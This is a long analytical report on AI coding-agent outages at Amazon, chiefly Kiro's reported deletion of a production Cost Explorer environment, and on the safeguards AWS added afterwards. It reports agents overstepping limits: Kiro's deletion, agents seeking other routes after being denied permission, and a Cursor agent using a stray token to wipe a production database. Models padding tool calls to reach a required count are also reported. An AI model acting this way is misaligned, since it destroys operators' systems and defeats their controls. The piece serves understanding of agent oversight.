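# Safeguards AWS added for AI coding agents after the Kiro and Amazon Q Developer incidents

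## The two incidents and what is disputed about them

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents out computing power, storage, databases and other services. It also makes and sells AI tools that write software, which Amazon's own engineers use too. A Financial Times report of 19 February, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), linked two of these tools, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer, to service disruptions inside the company.

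Amazon blamed user error, denied that one of the two events had affected AWS, and said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Judging those safeguards depends on knowing what went wrong, but the public record of that is limited to one newspaper's reporting from unnamed employees and a few company statements that are hard to reconcile.

### The tools and some terms

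The Financial Times described Amazon Q Developer, the older of the two tools, as an AI-enabled chatbot that helps engineers write code. AWS launched Kiro in July 2025. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro turns a user's prompt into a detailed specification, and then into working code, documents and tests. Kiro is an agentic coding tool, or coding agent, which is an AI system that not only suggests code but also runs commands and changes files or cloud resources itself. A bad command from an agent may therefore run before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's bad suggestion does no harm until someone acts on it.

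In this report, "production" means the live systems that customers use, as opposed to test systems. The "operator" is the engineer on whose behalf a tool or agent acts. In AWS, a "role" is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. If a role permits deleting a database, whoever holds the role can delete it. AWS applies the same permission check whether a person or a program sends the command.

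### December 2025: Kiro and Cost Explorer

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use to check their AWS costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

An environment here is the collection of resources that a piece of software runs on, such as servers, databases and their settings. Deleting and rebuilding one is a common way to clear a fault in a test system, where nobody needs the service to stay up, but in production it takes the service down until the rebuild works. The quoted phrase doesn't make clear how much of the environment Kiro deleted. *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the incident an approximate date of 15 December because the press reports say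 only "mid-December".

Employees also told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. By their account, the operator who ran Kiro had access to production, and the permissions Kiro received allowed it to delete. They said the engineers made their changes without the second person's approval that would normally have come first. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

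Amazon replied the next day in a post on its corporate website. It wrote that the affected service was AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to view and analyse their spending, in one of the 39 geographic regions into which AWS divides its data centres. It said that computing, storage, database and AI services kept running. Amazon gave the cause as "a misconfigured role", which it said could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson placed the event in one of the company's two regions in mainland China, in a fuller statement printed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

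These accounts overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was in use. It told the Financial Times that the tool's involvement was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This is consistent with the employees' sequence of events and blames one step, the permissions. Whether "user error" fairly describes the whole sequence is a separate question. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

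The length of the outage is also unsettled. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no figure of its own to compare with the 13 hours. The absence of customer inquiries is decent evidence that the outage did little harm but poor evidence that it was short, because Cost Explorer is a reporting tool. AWS's *Billing and Payment*, its documentation for customers in China, describes a service for viewing up to 12 months of past spending and forecasting the next three. A customer who cannot open it for half a day still has a working website, and many would not notice.

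Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills and persistently criticizes Amazon's public relations, objected to the phrase about one region in 39. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) argued that Cost Explorer had gone down for an entire partition, which is a group of regions that AWS runs separately from the rest of its cloud. Mainland China is one such partition, with regions in Beijing and Ningxia.

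AWS's documents support Quinn on this. *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020) places the endpoints (the network addresses at which software reaches a service) for both the Beijing and Ningxia regions in Ningxia. AWS's current documentation still lists a single Cost Explorer endpoint for China, in Ningxia. If the fault was there, customers in Beijing would have lost the tool as well. Amazon's count of regions can therefore be correct and still understate how many customers lost access, though the outage affected only one billing tool in one country.

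Quinn also described Kiro's action more technically, as "a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace in a production environment". CloudFormation is an AWS service that builds and manages a group of cloud resources from a written template. When an engineer changes the template, CloudFormation can make some changes in place, but others require it to create a new resource and remove the old one. If Quinn's description is accurate, "delete and recreate" was a routine CloudFormation operation, and the problem was that it ran in production.

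The basis for this version is weak. Quinn first told the story in a column for The Register, a technology news site, and LowEndBox's *The New Reality* quotes the relevant passage. Quinn based it on Reddit posts, comments on the incident and Amazon's own blog post, and introduced it with "it seems that". The column also said the user was "mistakenly in a production environment", a detail missing from both the newspaper's account and Amazon's. By March, Quinn had dropped the hedge without citing a new source. The story is plausible and compatible with a misconfigured role, because an engineer who believed they were working in a test system could do this kind of damage only if their role had access to production. But it is an informed reconstruction from second-hand material, and nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it on the record.

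### The earlier incident

Far less is public about the other event. The numbering is confusing, because the "second" incident in Amazon's statements came first. Several employees told the Financial Times that December was the second occasion in recent months on which one of the group's AI tools had been at the centre of a disruption, and three of them said the earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer. The newspaper gave no date for it, no length, and no name for the system that failed. (Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, summarising the report for Reuters, put both outages in December. The original dates only the Kiro incident to that month.)

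The remaining details of the earlier incident, involving Q Developer, come from remarks about both incidents. The engineers did not have a second person's approval in either case. The senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention", apparently referring to both incidents. If that covers the earlier one, Q Developer was acting as an agent and doing more than the word "chatbot" implies. None of the employees described what it did. This incident is separate from the July 2025 compromise of the Q Developer extension, in which an outsider planted malicious instructions in the product.

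### Whether a second event affected AWS

Amazon's account of this earlier event changed over about a day. Before publication, the company told the Financial Times, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and added that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". A reader would conclude from this that there had been two incidents, that AI tools had some part in both, and that the second had affected something internal.

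In a statement to The Decoder on 20 February, AWS described a single "brief event" in China but said it had added safeguards "following these events". In its blog post of the same day, Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noticed that this didn't match the earlier remark. After GeekWire published its story, an AWS spokesperson said that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside the AWS business, and that the newspaper was wrong on that point.

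That explanation can reconcile the statements. If an engineer in a part of Amazon outside AWS was using Q Developer when a system there failed, there would have been two incidents, both of which Amazon considers user error. The second would not have affected any AWS service, customer-facing or otherwise, so the claim that a second event hit AWS would be false.

The first statement is hard to reconcile with an event outside AWS. A company would normally say if its cloud division had nothing to do with an incident, and "customer facing" would be a strange qualifier to add. The phrase more naturally describes an internal AWS system. If that is what it meant, the blog post is accurate only if "impacted AWS" means "impacted AWS customers", and the spokesperson's explanation to GeekWire is wrong. The plural "these events" is weak evidence for the same reading, since it implies that AWS added safeguards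 after more than one incident, but it may just be loose wording.

So Amazon's final position is consistent, but it still contradicts the Financial Times. The newspaper's original report began by saying that both outages occurred in the cloud unit. One of its sources, a senior AWS employee, said that "we" had seen at least two production outages, though "we" could mean either AWS or Amazon. In March, weeks after the denial, the follow-up *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* again attributed at least two such incidents to AWS. The newspaper evidently still trusted its sources, but neither side has published anything that would let an outsider decide which account is correct.

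The dispute is over where the event happened. Amazon has not denied that it happened or that an AI tool was in use at the time. The location matters for the safeguards because, if the spokesperson is right, a rule that applies only to AWS engineers would not have covered the people involved in the earlier incident.

Amazon's internal postmortem of the December Cost Explorer outage could resolve many of the questions about it, but Amazon never shared the document publicly, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted. It was probably a Correction of Error (COE), Amazon's standard written review of an incident, its causes and its remedies, since Amazon described that process in its blog post and said it applied to "any incident (just like this one)".

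| | December 2025 incident | Earlier incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Cost Explorer failed in one mainland China region while an engineer was using Kiro | An incident took place somewhere in Amazon, and an AI tool was in use |
| Disputed | Whether the tool shares the blame with the engineer; whether the outage was "brief" | Whether it happened in AWS; whether the tool shares the blame |
| Unknown | The exact date; what the engineer asked Kiro to do; what Kiro deleted; what the postmortem found | The date, the system and the length; what Q Developer did |

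### The October 2025 outage

Both incidents are separate from the AWS failure of 19 and 20 October 2025, which took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. The October failure could be confused with the December incident because they lasted a similar time. The October failure lasted about fourteen and a half hours, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, and employees reported that the December incident lasted 13. But the October failure was much wider in scale, beginning in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, and spreading to server launches, network load balancing and customer sign-in.

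The cause was also different. DynamoDB relies on automated software to update its DNS records, the directory entries that tell other computers where to find it. One component draws up plans for the records, and several independent copies of a second component apply them. On 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old plan over a newer one. A second copy, clearing out stale plans, then deleted that old plan while it was in use. This left the directory entry for DynamoDB in the region empty, and the automation could not repair it, so engineers had to do so by hand. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS described it as a latent defect in conventional automation and did not mention any AI tool in its account.

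AWS publishes such summaries only for events with broad and significant customer impact. Its list includes the October outage but not the December Cost Explorer outage, which is consistent with Amazon's account that the latter was limited. As a result, outsiders know much more about how the October failure happened. AWS explained that fault step by step and described specific repairs. It switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and it promised to limit how much capacity a traffic balancer can remove at once. For December, Amazon published a three-paragraph post that mentioned "numerous safeguards" but named only one.

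## What AWS said it changed, and what it left out

By the end of 20 February 2026, Amazon had described its new safeguards in a comment to the Financial Times, a prepared statement for other news outlets, and its own post. The three descriptions differ, and each is only a few words long.

| Where | The safeguards as a whole | Safeguards named |
|---|---|---|
| Comment to the Financial Times, in its report of 19 February | "numerous safeguards" | Mandatory peer review; staff training |
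| Statement to The Decoder, CRN and others | "numerous additional safeguards" | "mandatory peer review for production access" |
| Amazon's post of 20 February | "numerous safeguards to prevent this from happening again" | "mandatory peer review for production access" |

Amazon mentioned staff training only in its comment to the Financial Times. The newspaper quoted Amazon on the "numerous safeguards" but paraphrased the two examples, so Amazon's exact words about training are not public. Some other outlets also mentioned training, including The Verge in Hart (2026), *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, but they were summarising the Financial Times. Amazon never withdrew the claim, and the training probably happened, but the only evidence for it is the Financial Times's paraphrase.

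The newspaper's version lacks the words "for production access", which appear in the other two. They matter because "peer review" in a software company often means code review, in which a second person checks a code change before it is merged or released. With the extra words, the phrase more naturally means that a second person must give approval before someone can act on live systems.

TechRadar and The Decoder printed the same statement word for word, so AWS was evidently sending out one text. It ended by saying that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". This request, called an authorisation prompt, asks the agent's own operator to approve an action before the agent takes it. AWS was defending Kiro by describing how it already worked, and did not present the prompt as something it added after December.

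### No announced limit on agents

In these statements, Amazon did not announce any new limit on what an AI agent may do. It said the cause was a role with overly broad permissions, and AWS very probably corrected that role, since that is the obvious fix.

Correcting the role would narrow one set of permissions that an engineer held, so it would limit Kiro only by limiting the engineer. A rule giving agents narrower permissions than their operators would be a much larger change, and Amazon has not said that it adopted one.

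Later AWS publications suggest that at least some of its engineers now restrict agents more tightly. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* is the most specific. Somarouthu's team runs the systems that connect Kiro to its AI models and uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent's unattended sessions have read-only access by default. This is one team's account of its own design, and Somarouthu did not connect it to the Cost Explorer outage.

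Other AWS material is for customers. In a security post, AWS advised them to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to design their controls accordingly. On 1 December 2026 it announced a service called Greenlight. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), Greenlight lets customers set rules for their agents and verify by mathematical proof that the agents will keep to them. Neither the post nor the announcement describes how AWS controls its own engineers' agents, and AWS does not appear to have added any detail to its February account of the internal safeguards.

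### What AWS has not disclosed

The Stack, a technology news site, noticed two gaps in the phrase "mandatory peer review for production access". AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer", or whether it meant production access for an agent. Several other things are missing as well:

- The start date. Amazon told the Financial Times that the safeguards followed the December incident, and it used the past tense, so the rule presumably took effect between mid-December and mid-February.
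- The teams and systems covered. AWS runs hundreds of services, and Amazon did not say whether the rule applies to all of them or to any part of the company outside AWS.
- Whether the rule binds people, agents or both. If Amazon still treats an agent as an extension of its operator, approval for the engineer carries over to the agent, and the reviewer may not know that an agent will do the work.
- What one approval covers. "Access" could mean permission to hold a role indefinitely, permission for one session, or permission for one change. Under the loosest version, an engineer with an approved role could let an agent use it months later with no further check.
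- Exceptions for emergencies. Waiting for a reviewer is costly when a service is down, so a company may let engineers skip approval during an outage. The senior AWS employee described engineers letting an agent "resolve an issue", which is the kind of work such an exception might cover.
- How AWS enforces the rule. Software that refuses access until a second person approves is much harder to skip than a written policy.
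- What the training contains, who takes it, and whether it deals with AI agents at all.

Some outlets have filled these gaps with details that AWS did not give. AI CERTs, a certification company, listed training "focused on identity and access boundaries" and extra protection against unauthorised deletions among AWS's measures, but neither is in the February statements.

It is also unclear how much of the peer review was new, because Amazon has never described the old rule. AWS apparently had some such practice before December, since the Financial Times's sources described a second person's approval as normal. "Mandatory" may therefore mean that AWS removed ways to bypass an existing check, which fits both accounts.

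### The Correction of Error process

The safeguards probably came from a Correction of Error (COE), Amazon's internal incident review. AWS explains the process in *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* for customers who may want to copy it.

A COE begins after the team has stopped the harm to customers. The team records who was affected and how badly, then writes a timeline that starts with the first trigger, even if nobody noticed the problem until later. The team must explain any gap in the timeline of more than 10 to 15 minutes. It then examines how it detected, diagnosed and fixed the fault, answering questions such as how it could halve the time each step took.

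To find the cause, the team uses the "five whys" method, asking why about each answer in turn. In AWS's example, the team traces a problem to an action, and the action to a typo. Nothing caught the typo because nothing validated the code, the process did not include validation, and the shell (the program where the engineer typed the code) had no validation feature. The team then plans a remedy for every answer, so that it fixes the conditions that led to the mistake as well as the mistake itself.

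AWS tells teams that "human error" as a root cause may indicate a missing check, and that they should always ask why the error was possible. The actual review of the Cost Explorer incident is not public, but the employees' account can illustrate how a team might answer that question. In this example, the service failed because Kiro deleted its environment. Kiro could do so because it had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad because someone had misconfigured a role. The mistake reached customers because one engineer could act alone. Correcting the role would narrow the permissions, and mandatory peer review would involve a second person. A company could therefore call an incident user error and still identify several changes to make to its systems.

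The main product of a Correction of Error (COE) review is a list of action items, each of which must have a priority, a responsible person and a due date. AWS says a COE has six to eight items on average, and gives 14 days as an example of an internal deadline. Amazon's "numerous safeguards" may therefore be an ordinary list of six to eight items, two of which are public. The others could be important, such as a limit on agents, or minor, such as a new alarm.

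Senior people at AWS examine these reviews. *How AWS SDM Dive Deep (5)*, a software development manager's account of working there, describes presenting a COE at the weekly operations meeting to much of the senior engineering leadership and 200 to 300 managers and engineers. The manager later joined a group that helps other teams write better COEs. Given the named owners, the deadlines and this scrutiny, AWS probably carried out the safeguards it listed.

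Outsiders have no way to confirm AWS's account. AWS's guidance page for customers, *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, recommends communicating causes and corrective actions "as appropriate, tailored to target audiences". AWS seldom publishes full post-mortems of its own incidents; The Stack counted roughly one a year.

### Common misreadings

Many accounts describe the new rule as a review of AI-written code. Quinn called it "mandatory peer reviews for AI-generated production changes". In *Amazon's Internal Probe*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) presented AWS's phrase as a "mandatory peer review policy for AI-generated code". *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists "new controls specifically for AI tool usage" among AWS's measures.

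AWS's phrase covers access to production but doesn't mention code or AI. An agent with the right role can cause an outage by deleting a database, without writing any code that a colleague would review. Code that an agent wrote can also cause an outage if an automated release system sends it to customers, without anyone logging in to production.

AWS has since released a product whose code no person reviewed. On 11 November 2026 it published AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS services on developers' own computers so they can build and test software. Goldberg (2026) explained in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that AI agents wrote all of the code and that the team "hasn't written or reviewed any of the code". The team relied on guardrails instead. In the original experiment, which used Kiro, these included tests that had to pass against the real AWS first, and then against the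 imitation the agent built. Customers download the emulator, and it is not one of AWS's live systems, so releasing it need not conflict with a rule about production access. The release does show that AWS does not require a person to review all AI-written code.

Wondrasek also quoted Steve Tarcza, who said at an AWS event in London in April 2026 that a human must approve every step in which an AI changes something. That would be far stricter than the rule AWS announced. But Tarcza is a director at Amazon Stores, the retail business, so his remark does not establish AWS's policy, even though he made it at an AWS event.

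Another mistake is Hart's statement that Kiro "normally requires sign-off from two humans to push changes". Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* made a similar claim. This seems to be a misreading of the Financial Times, which reported that engineers normally needed a second person's approval. That rule applied to Amazon's staff, whereas Kiro by default asks only its operator. A customer who expected Kiro to have a built-in second reviewer would be relying on a check that Amazon never described.

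AWS did not announce that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes. It referred only to a "peer", which ordinarily means a colleague, senior or not. The Financial Times's March article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported the senior sign-off requirement from a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, for a meeting of Amazon's retail business. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* presented the requirement alongside the earlier AWS incidents, as though they had led to it.

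Amazon also disputed the March coverage. In a post on 11 March, it said that the retail incidents did not involve AWS and that reports that Amazon had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" were false. If that denial covers the whole company, the AWS rule must apply to production access whatever tool an engineer uses, not only to engineers using AI. That is also the most straightforward reading of the February wording. But the March post was about retail outages, so its denial may not have been meant to cover AWS's rule.

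## User error or AI error

Whether Amazon chose the right safeguards depends on what went wrong. If an engineer simply had too much access, narrowing that access is enough. If Kiro also made a bad choice, another agent could make the same choice wherever its permissions allow. Amazon argued that the problem was access. Its case, as it appears in Amazon's post and in the remarks that The Decoder collected, has three steps:

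1. The engineer's role was misconfigured and allowed too much.
2. Any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem.
3. The fault was therefore in access control, and it was a "coincidence" that an AI tool was involved.

The claim about the role is probably true, since nobody has contradicted it and it fits the employees' account that Kiro worked with the operator's permissions. But "broader permissions than expected" is vague. It could mean that the engineer should have had no access to production, or that the engineer needed some access but not permission to delete. Some engineers at AWS must be able to rebuild Cost Explorer when it breaks, so the correct role for them would include deletion, but Amazon's account implies that this engineer was not one of them.

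Amazon is also right that other tools could have caused the damage. But to call Kiro's involvement a coincidence, it needs to show that the outage would have been about as likely if the engineer had worked by hand.

Three separate questions are involved here: what made the damage possible, what chose the damaging action, and who is answerable for it. The misconfigured role answers only the question of what made the damage possible. For an outage like this one, the chances multiply:

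chance of outage = chance that the role permits deletion × chance that its user chooses deletion × chance that nobody stops it

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one role in 100 wrongly permits deletion and that nobody checks. Faced with a certain fault, an engineer chooses deletion once in 1,000 times and an agent once in 100. The outage then happens once in 100,000 tasks by hand and once in 10,000 with the agent. Every one of these outages involves a misconfigured role, and a person could have caused any of them, yet the agent makes them ten times as frequent. Using the agent would instead reduce outages if it chose deletion less often than engineers do, and Amazon's argument is consistent with either case.

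### Three users of the same role

In a hypothetical case, Cost Explorer is showing some customers last month's figures. A careful engineer, a fixed script and an AI agent each get the same bug report and the same role, which permits deleting the production environment.

The engineer reads the logs and considers what might have gone wrong. The engineer may think of deleting the system but, knowing that customers are using it, would probably try something less drastic first. An engineer who mistakenly believed it was a test system might delete it without hesitation.

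The script runs the steps somebody wrote into it, so however broad its role, it cannot delete the environment unless those steps include a deletion. A colleague can find such a command by reading the script before anyone runs it.

The agent receives the bug report as a goal and works out its own steps. It may correct one setting, or it may delete the environment and build a new one. The request need not mention deletion, so a colleague who read only the request could approve it without knowing what the agent would do. The agent might also take different steps on a second run.

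An engineer, a script and an AI agent with the same role can do the same damage, but the engineer acts on judgement, the script follows written instructions and the agent makes its plan as it goes. The phrase "any developer tool" therefore groups together things that fail in different ways. The agent is not necessarily the most dangerous of the three, since a tired engineer or a badly written script could easily do worse.

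AWS draws the same distinction when it advises customers. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes agentic AI as "a qualitative shift in how software operates", because traditional software executes fixed instructions while agents plan and carry out their own sequences of actions. In the security post where it tells customers to assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow, AWS added that agents work at machine speed, "so the impact of misconfigured permissions scales quickly". On that view, a misconfigured role is a bigger problem when an agent holds it, which is hard to reconcile with calling the agent's presence a coincidence. AWS gave a similar reason for its Greenlight service. Wheatley explained that developers usually test how an agent behaves in particular scenarios, but an agent that handles thousands of unusual tasks a day will meet situations nobody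 tested.

In October 2025, AWS had an outage in which its DNS software deleted a plan that was still in use. The software needed permission to delete old plans, and AWS blamed a bug in the automation, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* noted. Unlike in the Kiro case, nobody has suggested that the DNS software's permissions were too broad. Still, AWS treated the way its software selected an action as a cause of the October outage, and a full account of the December outage would do the same for Kiro.

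### What chose the deletion

In response to Amazon's argument, Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error, but no person did. That objection is fair if Kiro chose the deletion, but Amazon has not disclosed enough to establish whether it did. The engineer might have told Kiro to delete and recreate the environment, in which case "user error" would be a good description. Kiro might have proposed the deletion and the engineer approved it, so that both contributed. Or Kiro might have acted without asking. The employees' account favours the last possibility, since they said that Kiro chose the action and that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but did not say whether it asked on that occasion.

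Amazon's security staff have seen agents make this kind of choice. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on one destructive path, such as deleting and recreating the database, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Brandwine called this "goal-seeking behavior", and it can happen without malicious instructions.

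Brandwine did not connect this behavior to the December outage and, in The Next Web's account, gave no figure for how often it happens. But it closely resembles what Kiro reportedly did, and Brandwine was describing a recurring problem that Amazon had already tried to fix. That makes it less likely that the deletion was a freak event or that Kiro was simply following an instruction.

Amazon's best point is that a correct role would have stopped the deletion. This is almost certainly true of that particular command, since AWS refuses any command that a role does not permit. But Brandwine said that telling an agent it lacks permission to delete a database does not solve the problem, because the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal, and that explaining that the deletion would harm production worked much better.

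SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes a case outside Amazon. Jer Crane, who was building a small software company called PocketOS, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude. The agent was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. When a credential did not match, it searched for a fix and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It then deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Amazon could fairly argue that this was also an access failure, because an agent working in staging should not have been able to reach production. But the agent reached production only after looking for a way around the credential mismatch, which a fixed script would not have done.

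Good evidence also supports Amazon's side. The agent that investigates alarms for Somarouthu's team has read-only access by default, and Somarouthu reported that one outdated line in a reference document led it to put mistakes into several tickets before a person noticed. With broader permissions, the same kind of error could have led to a harmful change. Narrow permissions limited the damage the agent's mistakes could do, though they did not improve its judgement.

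### How agents come to act on false assumptions

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AWS researchers, describes one way an agent can arrive at a bad action. It studies the harness, the software that passes an AI model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The researchers built their own harness and ran 38 models from seven families on four sets of programming tasks. In the main part of the study, 21 models attempted 1,320 tasks five times each, for a total of 138,600 runs. Further runs brought the total to 153,990.

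Researchers found that a model which reasons for too long without checking begins to assume things about its environment. It may then issue commands with little basis or skip necessary checks. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, the researchers' summary for Amazon Science, adds that such assumptions may look coherent but are "often misaligned with the actual system state". This could end in a deletion, because an agent that wrongly assumed it was in a test system would have little reason to avoid rebuilding it, but nobody has said that Kiro made this mistake.

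The remedy was to push models to check more and reason less. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) improved the balance between the two, but Gemini and Grok often responded to the same prompt by making empty calls until they reached 50.

Models also took different routes to equally good results. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues compared an agent's code at each moment with the closest known correct fix:

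distance = 1 − (changed lines of the fix already in the agent's code ÷ all changed lines of the fix)

The distance is 1 before the agent has done anything useful and 0 once its code contains the whole fix. If the distance rises, the agent has undone some of its progress. The researchers call this backtracking and measured it as the current distance minus the lowest distance the run had reached. On one set of 500 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same success rate, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked at 0.047, compared with 0.014 for Claude. Backtracking is not always a mistake. In one Gemini run, the agent deliberately reversed a change, found a second bug and then solved the task.

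So an agent's actions depend on the model, even when the task is the same and the tools are similar. This is good evidence against treating all tools as interchangeable, but only indirect evidence about what happened in December. The agents worked in isolated containers, where a bad command could not harm a customer. The study also compared models with each other, not with human engineers, so it cannot show whether an agent is more likely than a person to delete something important.

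The research also complicates the phrase "AI error", because the harness can cause errors too. A model may request a change to one line of code, but the harness may change every line that matches. If Quinn's unconfirmed reconstruction is right, something similar could have happened in December, with Kiro requesting a seemingly modest template change that CloudFormation carried out by replacing resources. The Financial Times's sources said that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which suggests a deliberate step, but only Kiro's logs could show whether it was.

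In *‘We may be flying blind’*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Anoop Deoras, a co-author of the study who directs applied science for agentic AI at AWS. Deoras argued that agents need a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can fail safely before they touch production. Without one, Deoras said, an agent will either be too conservative or "take actions that we deem very risky". A correctly configured role addresses only part of this concern about what agents choose to do.

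### Who is answerable

According to The Next Web, Brandwine said that whoever deploys an agent must answer for any outage its scripts cause. This is a sensible rule for a company, because nobody can discipline software, and engineers who know they will have to answer for an agent have a reason to supervise it. But holding someone responsible for an outage doesn't explain what caused it, since a manager can be answerable for an employee's mistake without having made it.

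Calling the incident "user error" blurs this distinction and may also blame the wrong person. Amazon said the role was misconfigured but did not say who configured it. In many companies, an administrator or a shared template sets an engineer's permissions. If that was so here, the engineer's only error may have been to trust Kiro with a role that somebody else had made too broad. Amazon's review process tells teams to ask why a human error was possible, so it would also look beyond the engineer.

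Quinn objected that Amazon presents the result as AI innovation when an AI tool works, and blames a person for poor supervision when something breaks. The criticism is more about public relations than engineering, but a review that blames only the engineer also carries a practical risk. It will tend to produce remedies aimed at engineers, such as training, and may leave the agent unchanged.

Amazon's fixes went beyond the cause it gave. Correcting the role would have been enough if it had been the whole problem, but Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review, which can catch a bad choice by a person or an agent. Companies often respond to human mistakes by adding checks, so The Decoder went too far in seeing a tension between the claim of user error and safeguards added only afterwards. Still, the new rule makes most sense if Amazon saw a risk in letting one engineer act alone, whatever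 the role allowed.

### Whether mistakes are more common with AI tools

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may well be right, since it has far more data than any outsider and two incidents are too few to establish a rate. Even Quinn doubts that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon has unusually many outages. Conventional automation did much more damage in October than Kiro did in December.

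But Amazon published no figures, and a lack of evidence means little unless somebody has looked for it. Some contrary evidence has since emerged from its retail business. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had linked a run of incidents partly to changes made with generative AI, and that this wording was later deleted. Amazon said publicly in March that only one of the recent retail incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause. Neither account includes the number of changes engineers made with and without AI tools, so neither gives an incident rate.

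The most direct test would be to compare incidents per production change with and without agents. The tasks would have to be similar, because agents will look safer than they are if engineers give them the easy jobs, and less safe if engineers use them mainly for difficult faults. The roles would have to be similar too, or the result would mostly reflect who had broad permissions. Amazon would also need to measure the harm done, since agents could make mistakes no more often than people but make larger ones.

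Outages are rare, so it would take many changes to learn much. When something has not happened in n independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose changes made by hand cause an outage once in 10,000. If agents made 3,000 changes without an outage, their true rate could still be one in 1,000, ten times the rate for changes made by hand. Amazon could get an answer sooner from near misses, by counting how often agents and engineers try to delete something in production, including attempts the permission check refuses.

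Amazon can probably collect much of this now. Somarouthu's team logs every step its agent takes and has calculated that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. Brandwine said in June that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show when an agent acts on a person's behalf. It is less clear whether Amazon could collect this in February. If Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of its operator, the logs might have recorded Kiro's actions in December under the engineer's name, and Amazon would have struggled to tell the agent's mistakes from the engineer's.

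## A second person's approval before production access

Mandatory peer review could help whichever account of the December outage is right, because a second person might notice an engineer's mistake, an agent's bad plan or a role with overly broad permissions. How much it helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who knows only that an engineer wants to work on a live system can't object to a deletion that hasn't been proposed yet.

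### How it differs from other checks

Peer review for production access can be read as requiring a second person's approval before someone gets permission to act on live systems. In a strict version, software blocks the engineer's commands until a colleague approves.

In *SEC11-BP04 Manual code reviews* (2023), AWS tells customers to require code review before code reaches production. That review covers only the code itself, so the reviewer never sees a command sent straight to a live system.

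An authorisation prompt goes to the agent's own operator, so no second person checks the action. People can also be less careful with prompts than with code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. A company whose engineers review code carefully therefore can't assume that they check their agents' commands with the same care.

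A change-management record is a ticket that sets out what someone plans to change, when, and how to undo it. Companies use these tickets to coordinate work and investigate failures. The ticket system is often separate from the permission system, in which case a ticket does little to prevent an outage, because an engineer can act without one or fill it in afterwards.

### Amazon's published release process

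Amazon had a demanding review process long before Kiro. Clare Liguori, a principal software engineer at AWS, described it in the June 2020 article "Automating safe, hands-off deployments", which AWS (2021) reprinted in full in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. The article covers a typical AWS service, and details may have changed since.

Every change to application code, configuration or infrastructure begins with a code review. A member of the team that runs the service must approve the change, and the release pipeline, the software that carries changes to production, blocks any change without that approval. The reviewer also considers whether the team can safely reverse the change, since nobody else has to approve it before it reaches customers.

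The pipeline then tests the change in several practice environments, the last of which resembles production as closely as possible. After that it releases the change in stages:

- It starts with "one box", a single machine or similar small unit that typically handles at most 10% of requests in its area.
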